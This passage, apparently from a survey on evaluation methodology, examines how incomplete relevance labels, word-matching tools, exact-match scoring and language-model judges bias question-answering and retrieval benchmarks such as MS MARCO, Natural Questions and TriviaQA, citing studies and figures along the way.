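Gupta and MacAvaney then took 50 of the well-formed queries and searched the whole collection of 8.8 million passages with four ranking methods. BM25 put an answer in its top ten for 28 of them, and the best neural ranker, monoT5, did so for 34. Together, the four methods found answers to 35. The true number may be higher, because the neural methods only reordered BM25's top 100 passages. The collection also contains only passages that some annotator had seen, so these answers came from text that Bing's system had retrieved for other queries.

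The loss affects some kinds of question more than others. Annotators had no answer for 28% of the development queries that asked for a place, compared with 39% of those about a person and 47% of those that asked for a number or a description. MS MARCO therefore has too many "where" questions and too few that ask for a description.

To see whether this changes scores, Gupta and MacAvaney simulated stricter annotation by keeping only labels on the first passage shown, then the first two, and so on. Going from one passage to all ten increased the number of remaining queries from 8,192 to 55,542, monoT5's mean reciprocal rank from 0.332 to 0.365, and BM25's from 0.174 to 0.187. The order of the four methods never changed, but their scores were far apart to begin with, so the result doesn't show whether the order would also hold for systems that differ by a point.

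Natural Questions used a different search engine and gave annotators a whole article, so these percentages do not apply to it. It did discard queries on the same principle, but published no record of them that would allow a similar check.

### Relevant text that nobody labelled

The queries kept in MS MARCO often have relevant passages that were never labelled. Of the 6,980 development queries that researchers usually test on, 94% have exactly one labelled passage. Annotators were asked to answer the question, not to mark every passage that could have helped or to choose the best one. RocketQA's developers inspected unlabelled passages that their dense retriever ranked highly, and judged 70% of them relevant or highly relevant.

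Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, tested whether people prefer the labelled passage or a neural ranker's top passage. The two differed for 5,112 of the 6,980 queries (73%). Crowdworkers who saw both passages side by side picked the ranker's as the better answer to the question in 58.6% of cases.

For the query "what is ladder move", the labelled passage discusses climbing the corporate ladder, while the ranker's passage explains the "move" instruction in ladder logic, a language for programming industrial machines. The crowdworker preferred the ranker's passage, though neither is plainly wrong for such a vague query. The experiment shows that the labelled passage is often not the best one, but it doesn't show that the label is mistaken. The judgements were also noisy, since workers preferred the ranker's second choice about a third of the time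 when its top passage was the labelled one.

A system that always ranked the labelled passage first would get a perfect score of 1 on MS MARCO. Arabzadeh and colleagues relabelled 500 queries by having crowdworkers compare the top passages from leading systems with one another and with the old labelled passage. On the new labels, ranking the old labelled passage first scored only 0.33, lower than 12 of the 16 real systems they examined, and the system that had been third among the 16 came first. The new labels favour the systems whose passages were compared, so 0.33 exaggerates the problem, but the old labels similarly favoured the passages Bing chose.

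Incomplete labels can still be good enough for training. *TREC Deep Learning Track* (2021) reports that systems seemed to benefit from training on MS MARCO's sparse labels even when they were tested on labels from NIST's assessors, who judged many more documents per query. A missing label does more damage in a test, where it counts directly against a system that finds a relevant passage the annotators didn't label.

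### Tools that select by shared words

A program that selects text by matching words misses answers that are worded differently from the question. QASent, a dataset from 2007, has this bias because its makers included a sentence only if it shared at least one content word with the question. They took the questions from the TREC contests and the sentences from documents that past contestants' systems had returned. Yang, Yih and Meek (2015), in *WIKIQA*, give the example "How did Seminole war end?" One right answer is that the Spanish Crown ceded the colony to the United States, and a sentence stating this need not contain "Seminole", "war" or "end".

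To build WikiQA, Yang and colleagues took 3,047 question-like Bing queries that had led users to click on a Wikipedia page. Crowdworkers judged every sentence in the page's opening summary, whether or not it shared words with the query. Of the sentences that answered the question, 20.3% shared no content word with it, and QASent's rule would have excluded them.

Yang and colleagues tested the same methods on both datasets. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks for putting a right sentence first.

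| Method | QASent | WikiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Counting shared words, with rare words weighted more | 0.675 | 0.513 |
| Paragraph Vector (similarity of text vectors) | 0.602 | 0.516 |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.623 | 0.628 |

Word counting beat the neural network on QASent but clearly lost to it on WikiQA. Part of the reason is surely that the network had 94 questions to learn from in QASent and 2,118 in WikiQA. Paragraph Vector is a fairer comparison because it did not learn from the labelled answers, and it also gained on word counting, trailing by seven points on QASent and drawing level on WikiQA. The questions also differ, since editors wrote some of QASent's, so the word rule can't explain the whole change.

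WikiQA also relied on a search tool. Bing's ranking influenced which page users clicked on, and the annotators saw only that page's summary. For 1,805 of the 3,047 questions (59%), the summary contained no answer.

TriviaQA's answers came from quiz websites, so no search tool influenced them, but tools selected all of its evidence. Joshi and colleagues sent each question to Bing, without the answer so as not to skew the results, and collected the top 50 URLs. They removed quiz sites and any URL containing "trivia", "question" or "answer", then downloaded the first ten remaining pages. They also used TAGME, which links names in a text to Wikipedia articles, to find articles on the people, places and things that each question mentioned. Each of these articles therefore shares at least a name with the question.

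Joshi and colleagues kept a document only if it contained the answer string, and they excluded the 13% of question-answer pairs that had no such document from the reading comprehension version of TriviaQA. A document can contain the string without supporting the answer. For example, a page that only describes *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 war film does not link it to the wartime campaign mentioned in one question. An annotator checked a sample and found that the documents supported an answer for 79.7% of the questions with Wikipedia evidence and 75.4% of those with web evidence.

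Karpukhin and colleagues replaced the Bing documents with passages chosen by BM25. Their dense retriever needed a correct passage for each training question, and TriviaQA, WebQuestions and CuratedTREC did not come with passages from their copy of Wikipedia. They used the passage that BM25 ranked highest among those containing the answer string, and dropped the question if there was none in the top 100. This removed 23% of TriviaQA's training questions, 28% of WebQuestions' and 17% of CuratedTREC's. On these datasets, the retriever therefore learned from passages found by word matching, although they had designed it to find passages that word matching misses.

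The harm seems to have been small. On Natural Questions, where annotators had marked the right passages, Karpukhin and colleagues found that training on those passages worked only slightly better than training on passages that merely contained the answer. Their retriever also outperformed BM25 on all three other datasets.

### PolQA: free search against checking candidates

None of these cases shows what annotators would have recorded for the same questions with a different method. *PolQA* (Rybak, Przybyła and Ogrodniczuk, 2022) tried two methods on one set of 7,000 Polish quiz questions, with a collection of about seven million Wikipedia passages.

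With the first method, free search, annotators looked for up to five passages per question, preferably from different articles, using any keywords in Wikipedia's own search, Google or another engine. With the second, they only judged whether each of five automatically retrieved passages answered the question. To find these passages, a program first reduced all words to their dictionary forms (lemmas), which matters in Polish because its words have many endings. BM25 then picked 100 passages, and a neural re-ranker reordered them to select the top five.

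| | Free search | Checking candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Question's lemmas found in relevant passages | 35.6% | 51.5% |
| Question's lemmas found in rejected passages | 28.7% | 47.9% |
| Seconds per passage | 75.5 | 13.6 |
| Passages that proved relevant | 89% | 38% |
| Questions with at least one relevant passage | 6,296 | 5,402 |

The relevant passages that the program proposed contain about half of the question's lemmas, while those that people found themselves contain just over a third. Rejected passages from the program overlap with the question nearly as much as its relevant ones, so the high overlap comes from how the program chose passages and has little to do with whether they answer the question.

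Checking candidates also missed more answerable questions than free search did. Rybak and colleagues found evidence for 6,516 of the 7,000 questions by at least one method. Candidate checking missed 1,114 of those (17%), and free search missed 220 (3%). A benchmark built only by checking candidates would have had to drop the 1,114 questions or treat them as unanswerable, even though Wikipedia contains the answers.

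Checking passages proposed by the program is attractive because it takes less than a fifth as long per passage as free search. But annotators rejected most of the proposed passages, so the advantage is smaller when only relevant passages are counted. Each relevant passage took about 36 seconds of work by checking and about 85 by free search.

Annotators who searched freely also used search engines, which favor passages that share words with the query, so free search is not a neutral baseline. The true effect of tools on overlap may therefore be larger than the 16 points in the table. But these annotators could search for a synonym or a guess at the answer, whereas the program always searched with the question's own words.

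Rybak and colleagues found that passages from free search trained a worse retriever than checked candidates did, although they had expected the more varied free-search passages to work better. A retriever trained on free-search passages put a correct passage in its top ten for 53.2% of the validation questions, compared with 59.3% for one trained on checked candidates. Training on the program's unchecked picks also beat free search, at 54.2%. On the test questions, the best retriever trained on checked candidates reached 62.0%, 10.55 points higher than the one trained on free-search passages. Some of that lead came from also using the rejected candidates as examples of wrong passages.

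Rybak and colleagues counted only passages from free search as correct in both evaluations, so the result cannot be explained by a biased test rewarding biased training. They attribute it to the re-ranker, a strong model whose choices the retriever could learn to imitate. Reader models, however, did almost four points better when trained on passages from the free-search method, and the complete systems performed about equally well.

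They recommend saving money by having annotators check candidates, and their results support this for training data. For the test data, however, they paid annotators to search freely. If they had tested on BM25's candidates, a retriever would have received credit only for finding passages worded like the question.

### What better retrievers find

A test with missing labels changes as search systems improve, because better systems return more text that the original tool never showed to annotators. Kochergin and Konovalov measured this in October 2026 on RECOR, a benchmark of questions asked during conversations. They ran four retrievers of increasing strength on 858 questions and looked at the cases in which none of the top five passages had a label. They used phi-4, a Microsoft language model, to check whether these passages supported the reference answer, rather than making the common assumption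 that unlabeled passages do not contain it. phi-4 classified the passages as supporting the answer in 28% of these cases for the weakest retriever and 72% for the strongest.

One question asks why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars. A retrieved passage explains that the meter relies on an enzyme specific to glucose, but the benchmark labels the passage irrelevant. If a system answers from it, the shortcut counts the answer as a failure to notice that the evidence was missing.

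The strongest retriever receives fewer wrong verdicts overall than the weakest, even though the share of wrong verdicts among questions with no labelled passage rises from 28% to 72%. The weakest retriever had no labelled passage for 71.6% of the questions and the strongest for only 18.4%, so wrong verdicts affect about 20% of all questions for the weakest and 13% for the strongest. However, when a good retriever returns no labelled passage, it has usually still found an answer, whereas a poor retriever usually has not.

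The pattern also appeared, less strongly, on MTRAG, a human-labelled benchmark, where the share rose from 23% with the weakest retriever to about 40% with the two strongest. To check phi-4's judgments, Kochergin and Konovalov gave the unlabelled RECOR passages to a small reader model. It answered 62–67% of the questions correctly when phi-4 had judged the passages sufficient and 23–30% when phi-4 had not. Without any passages, the reader model answered 1% correctly.

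In medicine, where thousands of people ask nearly the same thing, missing labels can outnumber existing ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enabling Efficient Chinese Medical Retrieval via Asymmetric Encoders*, examined two Chinese benchmarks built from online consultations. Both label a doctor's reply as relevant only to the patient who received it. They retrieved 50 documents for each query and had GPT-4o judge whether each was relevant. It found about 9 relevant but unlabelled documents per query in one benchmark and 19 in the other, or 17% and 38% of the documents it judged. People reviewed 500 of these documents and agreed that 92% were relevant.

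Other benchmarks have far fewer missing labels. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level questions with text and images, audited documents that its best retriever ranked highly. Of the 120 documents sampled for one group of tasks, 2.5% were relevant but unlabelled, compared with 3.3% for another group. Its annotators had instructions to look for related questions and label each document for all of them. This is practical for a carefully built expert benchmark, but much harder for hundreds of thousands of search queries.

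### Language models as annotators

Language models can judge far more passages than people have time for. For a new benchmark, Jiang and colleagues used three retrievers to collect a pool of 500 documents for each query, and had three language models (DeepSeek-V3, Doubao-1.5-Pro and GPT-4o) rate every document. They labelled a document relevant only if all three models rated it relevant, and discarded it if the ratings differed. The 734 test queries have an average of 8.4 relevant documents each. A clinician who independently labelled 5,000 query-document pairs agreed with 93.3% of the labels.

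Discarding cases where language models disagree makes the labels cleaner but the benchmark easier. Jiang and colleagues examined 100 of these cases and found that half were borderline and 38% came from models misunderstanding medical terms. A real search system has to handle such documents. They argue that the remaining material is still hard because only 26 of 100 sampled queries could be solved by matching words, but they relied on GPT-4o for that assessment too.

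Raw agreement can also look better than it is, because most documents are irrelevant to most queries and two careless judges would agree on those. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

If 90% of the pairs were irrelevant, two judges guessing in that proportion would agree 82% of the time, and an agreement of 93.3% would give a kappa of 0.63. *ARHN* (2026) reports much lower values. Two people looked for relevant passages among 500 that a training set treated as wrong answers although they resembled right ones. The kappa between their joint verdicts and those of three Qwen3 models ranged from 0.31 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. The models thus agreed only modestly with people on the task that benchmark builders want language models to do. The 92% that Jiang and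 colleagues report is compatible with this, because their reviewers saw only documents that GPT-4o had already called relevant, so they could not catch the relevant ones it had missed.

A more fundamental worry is circularity, a risk for which Kochergin and Konovalov cite a 2025 paper by Clarke and Dietz. If a language model is used to label which passages are relevant, a search system built on the same or a similar model will tend to make the same choices and mistakes, and will score higher on the benchmark for matching those labels.

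Jiang and colleagues' own retriever achieved the best average score, but it overlapped with the process that produced the benchmark. They built the part that reads queries from gte-multilingual-base, one of the three retrievers that had proposed documents for the benchmark, and used GPT-4o to label both training data for the retriever and test data. This overlap does not prove that the score is inflated. Proposing documents evidently did not guarantee a high rank, since the three retrievers that had done so came third, ninth and tenth on the search task among 14 existing retrievers tested without further training. No comparable check exists for the shared use of GPT-4o.

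*RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the size of the effect when a model judges finished answers. In a contest based on MTRAG, the team's system had seven language models answer each question, and GPT-4o-mini picked the answer that the passages supported best. GPT-4o-mini had also been one of the judges in the original MTRAG paper. When the team used it to score their system, the system got 0.82, about four points above the organisers' official score of 0.78. This difference did not decide the contest, as the system beat 25 other teams and the best baseline scored only 0.64. However, the official score also relied partly on language models.

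Using judges from several model families and testing each judge on cases with a known answer both reduce the risk. Kochergin and Konovalov paired every RECOR question with passages retrieved for a different conversation, which should almost never contain the answer. Qwen3-14B accepted none of the 858 sets, phi-4 accepted 4%, and one small model accepted 31%. Every judge's labels showed the shortcut getting less reliable as retrievers improve, but estimates of how unreliable it is varied widely between judges. Model-made labels are therefore safer for showing a trend than for measuring its size.

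Using human annotators does not remove the circularity if a single tool supplies the passages they read. MTRAG's annotators worked with passages from the ELSER retriever, and Kochergin and Konovalov note that the organisers acknowledge a probable bias in its favour. A test built from PolQA's checked candidates would favour BM25 in the same way. Drawing passages from many different retrievers reduces this bias, whether people or language models judge them, but passages that none of the retrievers return still go unlabelled.

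## How often is a correct answer marked wrong?

Under exact match, a system scores zero on a question if it words a correct answer differently from the annotators or finds one they did not record. The risk depends partly on how many reference answers the question has, which varies with how they were collected. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, counted an average of 13.7 reference answers per question for TriviaQA, 2.4 for WebQuestions and 1.2 for Natural Questions.

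TriviaQA's lists of accepted answers are long because nearly all its answers are things with their own Wikipedia article, and the benchmark accepts any alias for them. In Natural Questions, the references are the words that annotators highlighted on one page. *What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021) gives the example of a question about who runs Apple, where "Tim Cook" scores zero because the only reference is "Timothy Donald Cook". When a question in Natural Questions has several references, they often differ only in how much of the same text each annotator highlighted. One might highlight "Lenin" and another "Chairman Lenin", but nobody was asked to list his other names.

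### Eleven right answers to one question

The Natural Questions sample with 25 annotators per question shows how much such highlighting varies. Experts found 51% of the short answers clearly correct and 33% open to reasonable doubt, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues counted both groups, 84% in total, as acceptable.

Answers varied most for "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle", to which the annotators gave 11 different correct answers. Six people highlighted "to the lungs", four "the lungs" and four "lungs". Another six wanted something more precise, such as a phrase about the pulmonary valve and arteries, and the remaining five found no adequate short answer. Exact-match scoring treats "the lungs" and "lungs" as equal, but it treats "to the lungs" as different.

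Test questions have five annotators. If each would give a particular answer with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that the answer is missing from the list is

$$(1-p)^5$$

For "to the lungs", $p$ is 6/25, so the chance is 25%. For an answer that only one person in 25 would give, the chance is 82%.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also scored people as if they were systems, using five annotations of each question as the references. If at least two of the five contained a short answer, the person had to give one of those answers, and otherwise had to give none. The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of given answers that matched) and recall (the share of answerable questions with a matching answer). A single annotator had an F1 of 57.5, and taking the most common answer of 20 other annotators raised it to 75.7.

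Some of the single annotator's losses came from disagreement about whether the page contained an answer, so the 57.5 reflects more than differences in wording. But the higher score for the combined annotators shows that predicting what most annotators would highlight raises the score. A system trained on the benchmark's own questions can learn those habits, while a system without that training may word a correct answer differently.

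### When rejected answers reverse a ranking

Let $A$ be a system's measured accuracy and $f$ the share of its rejected answers that are in fact correct. Its corrected accuracy is

$$A+(1-A)f$$

In a hypothetical test, two systems answer the same 1,000 questions. Exact match accepts 500 answers from system A and 550 from system B, so their measured accuracies are 0.50 and 0.55. Human reviewers then find that 40% of A's 500 rejected answers are correct, compared with 20% of B's 450. Counting these answers adds 200 to A's total and 90 to B's, which raises their accuracies to 0.70 and 0.64. This correction moves A from five points behind B to six points ahead.

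If $f$ were the same for both systems, the gap between them would shrink to $(1-f)$ times its original size, but their order would not change. Exact match therefore ranks systems wrongly only if $f$ differs between them. In this example, the lower-scoring system ties the other once its $f$ reaches 0.28.

The formula assumes that every accepted answer is correct. That assumption fails if a reference answer is mistaken, or if a program accepts any long answer that contains the reference.

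### Why TREC could not reuse its judgements

At TREC, people judged the answers that competing systems returned. TREC's *Question Answering Collections* explains why those judgements were of little use for testing later systems. In document search, every document has an identifier, so a program can easily check whether people have already judged it. In question answering, people judge strings. Two systems seldom return exactly the same string, and a program can't easily tell whether the difference matters.

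TREC calls answer patterns, which are rules that each match many strings, "a partial solution". For the question about the right ventricle, a pattern could accept any answer that contains "lung", with or without "to the". TREC's human judges could mark an answer as unsupported by its accompanying document, but patterns can't detect this.

CuratedTREC uses such patterns instead of plain strings, so it can be used to test how well they work on systems built much later. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) ran seven recent systems on 444 CuratedTREC questions from the 2002 contest and had people judge the 1,872 different answers. Scoring with the patterns underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average but gave the same ranking of systems as the human judgments, except for two versions of InstructGPT, an OpenAI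 language model that answered from memory.

The patterns did change how modern systems compared with older ones. The winning system of 2002 scored 88.1%. It ranked ahead of every modern system when answers were scored with the patterns, but both versions of InstructGPT were two to three points better by human judgement. The older system probably had an advantage, because people had judged its answers in 2002 and the patterns were likely to cover its wording.

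### What people found when they re-judged answers

In the 2020 EfficientQA competition, three raters judged each answer from the leading systems. They worked out what the question meant, searching the web if necessary, and labelled the answer definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect. An answer counted as definitely correct only if at least two raters chose that label. Min and colleagues report that two raters agreed 85.7% of the time on whether an answer was definitely correct.

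Kamalloo and colleagues drew 301 random questions from NQ-open and collected 1,490 different answers from 12 systems. Two of the researchers judged each answer without knowing which system had produced it or whether it was a reference answer. They could use a search engine, and a third person settled the 202 cases where they disagreed.

The table shows some of the results. The last column is $f$, calculated from the two scores assuming that no accepted answer is wrong.

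| Study | System | Exact match | Judged by people | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientQA | Microsoft UnitedQA | 54.0 | 65.8 | 26% |
| EfficientQA | Facebook Hybrid | 53.9 | 67.4 | 29% |
| EfficientQA | UCLNLP-FB | 33.4 | 39.4 | 9% |
| EfficientQA | NAVER RDR | 32.1 | 42.2 | 15% |
| Kamalloo and colleagues | EMDR² | 53.2 | 73.1 | 43% |
| Kamalloo and colleagues | EviGen | 51.8 | 67.1 | 32% |
| Kamalloo and colleagues | FiD-KD | 50.8 | 73.1 | 45% |
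| Kamalloo and colleagues | DPR | 45.9 | 58.8 | 24% |
| Kamalloo and colleagues | InstructGPT, with 64 examples | 33.9 | 75.8 | 63% |
| Kamalloo and colleagues | InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 71.4 | 67% |

Two pairs of systems changed places in EfficientQA. Facebook's entry overtook Microsoft's, and NAVER's overtook the joint entry from University College London and Facebook, which had won the contest for systems under 500 MiB by exact match. The joint entry's $f$ may be low because it looked up the most similar question in a stored collection, which included all of Natural Questions, and returned the stored answer. Its correct answers therefore often used the annotators' own wording.

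The changes in Kamalloo and colleagues' study are larger. InstructGPT with examples rose from 11th place under exact match to first under human judgement. Its score rose by 42 points, far more than chance would explain, but its 2.7-point lead over the next systems could be due to chance, because a sample of 301 questions has a margin of error of about five points. FiD-KD and EviGen, which both found passages and wrote answers from them, are a real case much like the invented one. FiD-KD went from one point behind EviGen to six points ahead. Across all 12 systems, the rank correlation between exact match and human judgement was only 0.23, where 1 would mean the same order.

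$f$ also tends to be higher for better systems. Among the eight EfficientQA entries, it ranges from 8% for the weakest to 29% for one of the two strongest. Stronger systems make fewer real mistakes, so correct answers make up a larger share of what exact match rejects. Scores can therefore understate how far ahead the best systems are.

Both studies also examined why exact match rejected correct answers. The table below covers 50 EfficientQA questions with an answer that raters called definitely correct, and all 493 answers from the other study that people accepted but exact match rejected.

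| Reason | EfficientQA | Kamalloo and colleagues | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words | 60% | 50% | "about 930 BCE" and "around 930 BCE" |
| More or less detail | 14% | 15% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" |
| List or open-ended question | 6% | 21% | the US Postal Service as an example of a government monopoly |
| Ambiguous question or wrong reference | 20% and 2% | 14% together | "K'iche" as Mexico's largest ethnic group, instead of "Mestizos" |

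So half or more of the rejections concern only wording. In a tenth of Kamalloo and colleagues' cases, the reference was contained in a longer answer, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" where the reference was "1995". Such answers explain much of InstructGPT's low score when it was prompted without examples, which would have shown that the benchmark expects answers of a few words.

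The raters' verdicts are also debatable. For "who has the most superbowl rings", the three EfficientQA raters each gave a different label to "Pittsburgh Steelers", which is right if the question is about teams. Two of them called "Tom Brady" definitely correct, although two coaches have more rings. Because careful people can differ this much, a gap of a point or two between systems is little evidence that one is better, even after re-judging.

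### The same systems on Natural Questions and TriviaQA

If long answer lists help, exact match should reject fewer correct answers on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, tested the same five systems on both benchmarks. They removed questions whose answers change over time or are plainly wrong, which left 3,020 from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA, and then judged every system's answers themselves. In the automatic scoring, DPR with a reader called FiD had to match a reference answer exactly. The other four systems were language models that wrote longer answers, which counted as correct if they contained a reference answer anywhere.

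The columns headed "Rejected" show the gap between the two scores as a share of the answers that people judged correct.

| System | NQ: strings | NQ: people | Rejected | TriviaQA: strings | TriviaQA: people | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR + FiD | 59.2 | 68.9 | 14% | 73.5 | 81.5 | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7 | 65.5 | 23% | 71.0 | 78.4 | 9% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 57.9 | 73.0 | 21% | 76.7 | 84.5 | 9% |
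| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 61.8 | 78.8 | 22% | 82.1 | 90.2 | 9% |
| Bing Chat | 65.4 | 79.9 | 18% | 81.6 | 89.6 | 9% |

String matching rejected between one in seven and nearly one in four correct answers on Natural Questions, and about one in eleven on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA rate was nearly the same for all five systems, so their ranking did not change when people judged the answers. On Natural Questions, the system scored by exact match fell behind ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 under human judgment. String matching rejected more of the language models' correct answers on that benchmark, even though they were scored by a more lenient rule.

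These results also test the assumption that no accepted answer is wrong. String matching disagreed with the human verdict on 10.3% of DPR + FiD's answers to Natural Questions. Wrong rejections outnumbered wrong acceptances by 9.7 points, so about 10.0% of the answers were wrongly rejected and 0.3% wrongly accepted. Among the other nine sets of answers, the same calculation gives the highest rate of wrong acceptances, 2.3%, for ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions. The assumption is therefore nearly right for short answers but slightly overestimates the accuracy of long ones.

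### Would longer lists solve the problem?

Si and colleagues automatically expanded the lists of reference answers in Natural Questions and SQuAD by adding every alias listed in Freebase for each answer. They added "Joe Robbie Stadium" and four other names for "Sun Life Stadium", for example. For TriviaQA, they compared scoring with one answer per question against scoring with the Wikipedia aliases that the dataset's creators had released.

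| Dataset | References per question, before and after | Exact match, before and after | New acceptances that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1.00 → 14.03 | 49.9 → 54.7 | 50 of 50 |
| Natural Questions | 1.74 → 13.04 | 34.9 → 36.4 | 48 of 50 |
| SQuAD | 1.00 → 5.60 | 18.9 → 19.6 | 47 of 50 |

Accepting aliases added 4.8 points on TriviaQA, and systems already get this benefit wherever researchers use its full alias lists. It added only 1.5 points on Natural Questions, though the lists were nearly as long. When people re-judged answers from DPR, which uses the same kind of retriever, its score on Natural Questions rose by 12.9 points. Most of the correct answers that exact match rejects on Natural Questions must therefore differ from the reference in ways that a list of names doesn't cover, such as an extra word, a more precise date or another valid reading of the question.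 TriviaQA probably has a low rejection rate because of its clear questions and named answers as well as its long lists.

Adding aliases can also make a benchmark accept wrong answers. One SQuAD question asks for the semi-official nickname of Everton football club, with the reference answer "the people's club". Freebase treats this as another name for the club, so the program would also accept "Everton F. C.", which does not answer the question. When Si and colleagues used the longer lists to find more training passages, 16 of a sample of 50 additional SQuAD passages had a wrong answer. They suspect that question writers who worked from the opening paragraph of an article often asked about the alternative names it contains.

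### Language models as judges

A language model can compare an answer with a reference by meaning, but early versions did this well only for short answers. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge answers to Natural Questions. It matched human judgments on 93.6% of DPR + FiD's short answers, compared with 89.7% for string matching. On Bing Chat's longer answers, its agreement fell to 69.5%, below string matching at 82.3%. A second human judge agreed with the first on more than 95% of each system's answers.

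Some early model judges also accepted wrong answers. Kamalloo and colleagues found 47 answers from InstructGPT, prompted without examples, that contained unsupported claims and that people had judged wrong. As judges, InstructGPT accepted 30 of these and GPT-4 accepted 9. When InstructGPT was the judge, the version prompted without examples ranked first, nine points above the version that people preferred.

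More recent judges agree more closely with people. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) had eight language models answer questions from four reading comprehension datasets, then compared several scoring methods with human verdicts on 1,288 answers. The correlation with human verdicts was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for token F1 and 0.85 for the best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B. Exact match did unusually badly because the models often added words, and one model had no exact matches in the sample. The judges did well on numbers and worse on job titles.

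Ho and colleagues also found no sign that a judge favoured its own answers. But in the SemEval contest, a system scored about four points higher with a judge that had helped to choose its answers than with the official measure. The results may differ because Ho and colleagues' judges had a reference answer to compare with, which limits the influence of a model's own preferences.

The need for a better judge depends on whether the score is for a whole system or a single answer. *CUS-QA* (2025), a benchmark of questions that require local knowledge, compared automatic scores with human judgements at both levels. For whole systems answering questions about text, simple measures of string overlap correlated with human judgements at above 0.85, probably because so many of the answers were names. Language models were better at judging individual answers, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8.

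A judge also needs a rule for what counts as complete. The judge's instructions in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of knowledge in many fields, include a question about which version of a software library introduced a feature. The reference is "1.5.0", and the judge must mark "1.5" wrong as incomplete. This rule is defensible because the question specifies a three-part version number, but it is nearly as strict as exact match.

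SimpleQA originally required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. Haas and colleagues replaced this rule with an accepted range for each question. The longitude of Lilongwe, for instance, can be anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022. The change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same questions from 56.5 to 58.4. This 1.9-point gain is larger than the 0.4-point gap between the second and third models on their final list.

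They also had the judge grade each answer ten times, with high randomness, to find the ones it graded inconsistently. Its grades varied when a right answer came with additional information, when a number was close but not equal to the reference, and when a model hedged or could not find the fact. The reference answer to one question was "200" stars per hour, and one model answered three per minute, or 180 per hour. Whether that is correct depends on how much error the benchmark allows, so a more capable judge would not settle it.

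Human verdicts are also an imperfect standard for judges. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) rechecked student judgements of 400 language-model answers to Natural Questions. The students agreed with one another 92% of the time, but they marked some answers correct that had nothing in common with the reference.

### When the reference answer is wrong

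A judge that compares answers with a reference will usually repeat the reference's mistakes. Ho and colleagues dropped 39 of their 200 sampled questions because the reference was wrong, so the correlation of 0.85 applies only to questions with a correct reference.

*Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from a test of how well systems remember past conversations. The reference answer to one question is "$720", which includes a $500 workshop fee from outside the period the question covers. Grok 4.6 left the fee out, answered "$220" and got no credit in either of two runs, while a Claude Opus model included it and got full credit both times. Of the 470 answerable questions, Grok failed only 25 in at least one run, and the audit traced eight of those failures to the reference answers, one clearly and seven as borderline cases. When a system is this close to a perfect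 score, a few doubtful references can change its rank.

Correcting the reference answers by hand can change scores a lot. In *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025) revised the reference answers for 100 questions whose answers are lists, such as "Action comedy films from Taiwan or comedy films about martial arts from China". They collected every answer from the old references and from the systems they tested, checked each one against Wikipedia and other websites, and excluded debatable ones from scoring.

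On a measure that requires every reference to be present, a system that searched for documents scored 0.35 with the old references, and one that received the whole collection at once scored 0.28. With the new references, the researchers' own versions of these systems scored 0.55 and 0.50. The researchers conclude that wrong or debatable references caused a third or more of the apparent errors. By the earlier formula, $f$ is about 0.31 for both systems, so the gap between them narrowed but their order stayed the same.

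Corrections of this kind can favour the systems whose answers prompted them. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) made 106 corrections to a benchmark of questions about long documents. It found the mistakes by checking questions that one system had answered confidently but wrongly according to the old references. That search finds wrong references that lowered this system's score, but it misses wrong references that the system happened to match and right answers that only other systems gave. Scales and colleagues reduced this risk by pooling answers from many configurations, though nearly all of these used two versions of Google's Gemini. A new system can still return a right answer that nobody has checked, as at TREC.

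## Do these biases change which system scores best?

In 2019, Lee and colleagues found evidence that these biases can change how systems rank. They compared BM25 with ORQA, a system whose retriever they trained, on all five datasets. Both systems had the same kind of reader, so their scores differ mainly because they retrieved different passages.

Lee and colleagues first trained ORQA's retriever on Wikipedia text, without any questions. The retriever was given a sentence removed from a passage and had to pick the right passage from a batch. For example, one sentence describes animals that are slower than horses but have great stamina. Its passage is about zebras, but the sentence doesn't contain that word, so matching words is not enough. Lee and colleagues then trained ORQA on each dataset's own questions and answers. The table shows exact match scores on the test questions.

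| Dataset | Writer knew the answer | BM25 | ORQA | ORQA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | no | 26.5 | 33.3 | +6.8 |
| WebQuestions | no | 17.7 | 36.4 | +18.7 |
| CuratedTREC | mostly no | 21.3 | 30.1 | +8.8 |
| TriviaQA | yes | 47.1 | 45.0 | −2.1 |
| SQuAD | yes | 33.2 | 20.2 | −13.0 |

Lee and colleagues concluded that how systems rank depends on whether the question writer already knew the answer. When the writer knew it, they argue, finding the evidence resembles traditional document search, which suits BM25. They consider learned retrieval crucial when the writer didn't know the answer, because a system then has to work out what an underspecified question is about.

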